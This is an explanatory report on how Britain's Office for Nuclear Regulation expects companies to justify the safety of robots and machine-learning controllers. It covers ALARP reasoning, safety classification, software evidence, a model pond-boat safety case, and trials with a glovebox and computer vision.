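In Britain, the company that holds a nuclear site's licence must show that a robot's work will be safe before it begins, even if a testing firm has already certified the robot. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether the company has done enough. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes how European regulators moved from checking compliance with detailed codes to asking developers and operators for a reasoned argument, called a safety case. British nuclear licences follow the newer approach. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* explains that most licence conditions set a goal and leave the method to the company. The conditions don't list any tests that would make a learned controller acceptable, so the company has to work out what to show.

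### Hazards, options and ALARP

The work begins with a list of the hazards of one robot doing one task in one place. Anderson and Dennis want this list to cover normal and abnormal operation and every phase of the robot's life. Engineers then compare ways of doing the job in what the industry calls an optioneering study. For a pond survey, the options might be an autonomous boat, a boat steered by a person, and a camera on a pole. The engineers may favour a prototype that is not the best choice for this job if its long-term benefits outweigh its immediate drawbacks.

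The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires the company to make the risk from each hazard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Companies usually do this by following established good practice, and use a cost-benefit calculation only where no good practice fits. The law weights that calculation towards safety. According to ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components* (2025), a company has done enough when doing more would be "grossly disproportionate", so it can't reject a safeguard just because the cost is slightly more than the benefit.

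Suppose a pond boat without a guard would hit something twice a year, and each collision would give one worker 2 millisieverts (mSv). A guard that fails on 1 demand in 20 would cut the expected dose from 4 to 0.2 mSv a year. A second, independent guard of the same quality would cut it by another 0.19 mSv. If workers received 0.5 mSv a year maintaining the second guard beside the pond, it would increase the total dose, and the company could justify leaving it out. If the second guard cost £200 and needed no maintenance, the company would probably have to fit it.

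### How a dose becomes a reliability target

ONR's guide gives an example scheme for turning hazards into equipment requirements, though companies may use their own. In this scheme, engineers place each safety function in Category A, B or C based on the dose people could receive if nothing performed the function and how often the function has to act. They describe the function without naming a device, for example "prevent the boat from hitting the fuel racks", so that a preference for a particular design doesn't influence the category.

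The equipment then gets a class, which depends on the category and on how much the function relies on that equipment.

| Class | Role | Expected failures per demand, or per year in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principal means of performing a Category A function | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | Principal means for Category B, or a significant contribution to Category A | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | Any other contribution to a safety function | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

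Class 3 corresponds closely to safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and Class 2 to SIL 2, while Class 1 covers both SIL 3 and SIL 4. The class also determines the standards that engineers follow when they design, test and maintain the equipment.

Several rules prevent companies from choosing a less demanding class than the hazard requires. If two systems perform a function, the company has to name one of them as the principal means. It can't normally replace a Class 1 system with two Class 2 systems. A supporting service, such as a power supply, takes the class of the equipment it supports unless the safety function would still work if the service failed. A fail-passive robot's battery could qualify for this exception.

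For most robots, the dose determines the category. ONR's example charts mark demand frequencies of once in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years, which suit major faults in a reactor. If a robot needs its guard even once a year, its demand frequency is far above the highest of these, so halving the number of demands would not change the category.

### Two kinds of evidence for software

Software has no failure rate (λ) to put into a formula, so when a safety function depends significantly on software, ONR asks for an argument with two "legs". These are production excellence and independent confidence-building measures (ONR, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, 2023).

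Production excellence means showing that the developers worked well from the first specification to the final installation. They should follow recognised standards, run a quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check that it meets its specification.

In independent confidence-building, a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product. The team searches the program for faults, preferably with different methods from the supplier's, and reviews how the supplier designed and tested the product. It may also run statistical tests like those described earlier. A claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 tests without a failure.

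Without this two-part argument, a company can generally claim no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands for a computer-based system, which would cut the number of accidents to roughly a third. ONR chose this limit so that even a claim of 1 failure in 10, the weakest that SIL 1 allows, needs evidence of both kinds. Systems in higher classes need more evidence. ONR considers 1 failure in 10,000 demands the best that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based system.

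Designers can't avoid the limit by combining several small claims. Suppose a robot has three software safeguards, and the company claims that each fails on 3 demands in 10. Multiplying these rates gives about 1 failure in 37 demands, but ONR would accept a combined claim of only about 1 in 10, because the safeguards may share a fault.

Both kinds of evidence are hard to produce for learned software. Production excellence requires a complete and unambiguous specification, which nobody can write for a person detector. The independent team must examine the final version, so it would have to repeat the examination if the network were retrained. If that team finds many faults, the developers must also re-examine how they produced the software, in case the same process caused others. Adding training pictures after each mistake would not meet this requirement.

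Some of the independent checks need the source code, which the manufacturer of a ready-made robot must be willing to share. The Safe-ROS robot's designers have its code, and their published proofs would help show production excellence, but a separate team would still have to check the Python program that the robot runs.

### The pond boat's safety case

A safety case arranges all this as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement such as "the guard stops the boat before it damages a container". The evidence might be test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects those results to the claim. According to ONR guidance quoted in *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation*, a safety case is meant primarily to give the site's owner the information needed to manage the activity safely, and only secondarily to persuade the regulator.

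Anderson and Dennis wrote a model safety case for their hypothetical pond boat, with comments from ONR and Sellafield. The top claim is that the robot is adequately safe. This claim rests on the choice among options, the hazard analysis, the safety requirements, the design's compliance with them, the site's safety management, and compliance with standards and good practice. The case divides hazards into nuclear, conventional, physical and cyber-security groups, and works through one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents. Many other parts are placeholders because the boat is hypothetical and has no test reports.

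Their figure of less than 2 mSv for a collision comes from experience of such ponds. The argument then splits between the whisker guard (Method 1) and the rule-based program that steers away (Method 2). A real case would probably need only one method. If the company needed both as layers of protection, it would have to combine them into a single argument.

Method 1 is easy to justify. It contains no software, so the company can calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of the switches and relay. The company must also make a modest claim that the boat will not trigger the guard too often.

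Method 2 depends on software, so it needs both kinds of evidence. Its rules suit mathematical proof, but the academic tools mentioned earlier rely on Java, which is not meant for safety-critical work. Anderson and Dennis see the main obstacle as a lack of tools rather than a lack of method.

#### What if the dose estimate is wrong?

This argument depends on a collision giving a worker a dose of 2 mSv. ONR's "basic safety level" for workers on the site is 20 mSv for frequent faults, and above that it normally expects Category A or B functions and Class 1 or 2 equipment. A dose of 2 mSv is well below that level, so a Class 3 guard may be enough, provided nobody outside the site receives a significant dose.

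Anderson and Dennis consider the same safeguards suitable for anything from 2 to 20 mSv, so the estimate could be ten times too low without changing the design. If it were a hundred times too low, perhaps because the boat could crack a corroded container, the dose would be 200 mSv. The guard might then have to be Class 1, fail at most once in 1,000 demands and keep working after any single random fault. One set of whiskers and one relay would not meet that last requirement. If the main safeguard were a computer and the Category A function needed two diverse systems, ONR would also expect a second safeguard that did not use a computer.

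The boat and its software would be the same in both cases, so a site has good reason to pay for a survey of the pond before it pays to prove the software. It may also be able to lower the dose directly, for instance by moving fragile containers out of the boat's reach.

### A trial with a robotic glovebox

ONR has tested its approach to AI in two "regulatory sandboxes", workshops in which regulators and companies discuss how to justify a new technology without deciding on a real application. The 2023 trial covered AI for inspecting ageing equipment and for controlling robot arms in a glovebox, a sealed container in which people handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. The results are in ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*.

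Participants considered two ways of using the arms. A person could control them remotely while the AI pushed back through the controls to prevent collisions, or the AI could do the whole task while a person supervised. The main hazards were a leak from the glovebox and harm to the operator.

The participants concluded that nobody could yet give a failure probability for the AI. Earlier attempts to assign it a safety integrity level had also failed. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they recommended assuming that the AI's failure probability is 1 and designing the rest of the system to be safe enough when it fails. Classical functional safety treats an ordinary controller in much the same way.

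This assumption led them to change the container instead of the software. An ordinary glovebox might not survive a blow from a robot arm, so they proposed a containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. They also considered weaker arms. Unlike a safety function that has to detect each dangerous movement, a strong wall needs no sensor or decision, and it works however often the AI makes a mistake, as long as repeated blows do not weaken it.

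Participants in the trial also wanted the system to enter a safe state automatically when the AI fails and to give the operator enough time to decide what to do next. This rules out designs that require a person to take control within a second. For a glovebox, the company would still have to define the safe state, since an arm that freezes while holding a sharp tool against the wall may not be safe.

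The amount of evidence required depends partly on how much authority the AI has. It may advise a person, make decisions that a person checks, or act without any check. The participants recommended introducing the AI in phases, starting with little authority and tasks of low significance. They thought the software should stop learning before it is used. A robot that keeps learning might conflict with the licence conditions on modifying equipment and on operating instructions, because its behaviour would change without anyone's approval.

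### Writing a safety case for the glovebox

In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, a separate team (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) tried to write the safety case for such a glovebox. They used real hardware with two robot arms, but the AI that would control the arms was hypothetical. They followed SACE, a University of York method for arguing that a complete autonomous system is safe. Its companion method, AMLAS, covers a single learned component.

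Under SACE, engineers first describe where the robot will work, what it can do and which situations it will meet. They then examine each decision the robot makes and compare the software's record of the situation with the actual situation. For example, the arm may be carrying an object towards its own mounting frame while the software has marked the path as clear. If the arm continues, it could damage the frame and breach the glovebox. The team therefore required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame. They also required a tool check before the arm grasps a radioactive object, in case the wrong tool is attached.

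Conventional failure analysis could miss both accidents because either can happen without any part breaking. The number of combinations grew so quickly that analysing the whole glovebox would have taken too long, so Mulvana and colleagues limited the work to four activities: moving to a destination, grasping an object, classifying an object and preparing to cut a sample. The case was about 40 per cent complete when they reported.

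The team expects this kind of analysis to roughly double the time an organisation spends on safety assurance at first, because it is done in addition to the conventional safety case. SACE requires engineers to validate the result of each phase but does not explain how. The team relied on peer review to judge whether they had considered all the relevant conditions, so some may be missing.

The team also found that engineers can't apply SACE after choosing the hardware, because the analysis is supposed to shape the design. But the team found that nuclear projects seldom start from scratch, and its own glovebox already existed. A company that wants to add autonomy to an existing robot would have the same problem.

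Existing guidance on nuclear safety cases covers sites and facilities, not individual machines. The team found that their approach conflicted with the licence conditions in some respects. They also found many decisions that ordinary automation could make just as well. For instance, if the samples always arrive in the same place, a fixed sequence of movements can replace a learned one, which leaves the company with much less to justify.

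### A trial with computer vision

The second trial, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026, covered supervised machine learning that analyses images and does not keep learning in use. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with British regulation. The report adds that this finding is not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application.

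One proposed system sorts X-ray images of welds into those with and without defects, then decides which defects need action. A human expert reviews only a sample of its decisions. The target is to detect 90 per cent of the defects that need action, with 95 per cent confidence, which is the current industry standard. As with the humanoid's stops, 29 successes out of 29 would be enough. The low target helps to explain why the project looked feasible. The target is also hard to test, because good manufacturing leaves few real defects to learn from.

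The other use was handling nuclear waste. One system would estimate how runny a sludge is from video of falling drops and advise an operator how full to make a storage container. Another would pick out particular items during the separation of intermediate-level from low-level waste. So far it detects about 80 per cent of these items, and a conventional gamma detector then checks the radioactivity of those it finds. The current manual process puts no items in the wrong category, and the developers want to match that while working faster.

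If the gamma detector measures only the items that the AI picks out, it will catch false alarms but not the one item in five that the AI misses. To catch those too, it would also have to measure everything that the AI rejects.

In some of these uses, other steps in the process limited the consequences of an AI error. The result is therefore encouraging for a leak detector that only requests extra stops, but it provides little evidence about a learned controller that drives a robot near fragile waste. ONR wants to move gradually towards uses with more autonomy and more serious consequences.

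### Guidance outside Britain

The nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada published joint principles for AI in September 2024. As ONR summarises them, they cover existing engineering practice, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management over the system's life, and a documented case for the AI. The principles are high-level and do not include a failure rate or a test that a robot must pass.

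The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published a broad introduction to AI in the nuclear power industry, covering data, explaining AI decisions, and how people work with AI. In April 2026 it was still preparing a document on the safety and security implications.

Older international rules are more definite. Western European regulators require a different means of protection wherever a company can't show with high confidence that a reactor's computer-based protection system is sound. IEC 61226 (IEC, 2021) follows the IAEA's safety guides and sets out how to classify control and electrical systems in nuclear power plants. ONR's classification guide is consistent with this standard, and ONR considers the standard's principles relevant to other nuclear facilities too.

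The United States has traditionally written more detailed rules for its reactors than Britain, where a company can propose its own arrangement and argue for it. The US regulator has been revising those rules since 2025. Its design criteria have long required protection systems to be separate enough from control systems that adequate protection remains if one control component fails. Another rule has required reactor protection systems to meet a named edition of IEEE 603, an engineering standard, unless the regulator authorises an alternative.

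Under detailed rules, a designer knows in advance what will pass, but the rules may not fit a machine that the people who wrote them never imagined. ONR concludes that setting goals suits AI better because rules and standards take time to mature, though it is judging its own system. But the glovebox project shows that, under this system, the first company to use a new kind of robot has to work out for itself what counts as enough evidence.

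### Do the demands keep useful robots out?

Supporters of robots complain that these demands leave people exposed to radiation doing work that machines could do. Luckcuck reports from the 2019 workshop that nuclear companies mostly made no safety claims for software and assumed it would fail. Some believed the companies did not want autonomy, while others believed ONR would not readily permit it. This stand-off seems to have delayed even partly autonomous robots.

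The earlier figures for the pond boat show how delay can increase workers' radiation dose. Suppose workers who survey the pond by hand receive 5 mSv a year between them. Using the boat with one guard would reduce the expected dose to 0.2 mSv a year, a saving of 4.8 mSv. If the company spends a year justifying a second guard before it uses the boat, workers receive that 4.8 mSv in the meantime. The second guard saves at most 0.19 mSv a year, so it would take about 25 years to offset the extra dose.

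The opposite complaint is that relaxing the demands would make people's safety depend on software that nobody knows how to justify. Research that ONR commissioned and published in April 2026 supports this concern. It found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, although AI combined with other technology could work in many nuclear applications. If each of the boat's collisions could cause a dose of 200 mSv, using it early with the same single guard would raise the expected dose to 20 mSv a year, four times what the workers receive doing the job by hand.

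Each complaint is therefore right about some robots. The first is strongest when a failure would cause a small dose and a simple guard can prevent it. In those cases the British system requires less than many people assume, because under Method 1 the company only has to make a modest claim about how often the boat triggers its guard and doesn't have to fully justify the learned software. The company still has to write the safety case, and under ALARP it can count the dose that the robot saves.

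For robots between these extremes, ONR suggests starting with strict controls and removing those that experience shows to be unnecessary. An inspection robot might begin with a low speed limit and a person watching every mission. After enough missions without a failure of its guard, the site could let it work unwatched under the same speed limit. The designers have to plan for this from the start by recording every demand on the guard and making the limits adjustable. The experience applies only to the software version and place in which it was gained. Both trials found that a company that moves the AI to a new task has to validate it again.
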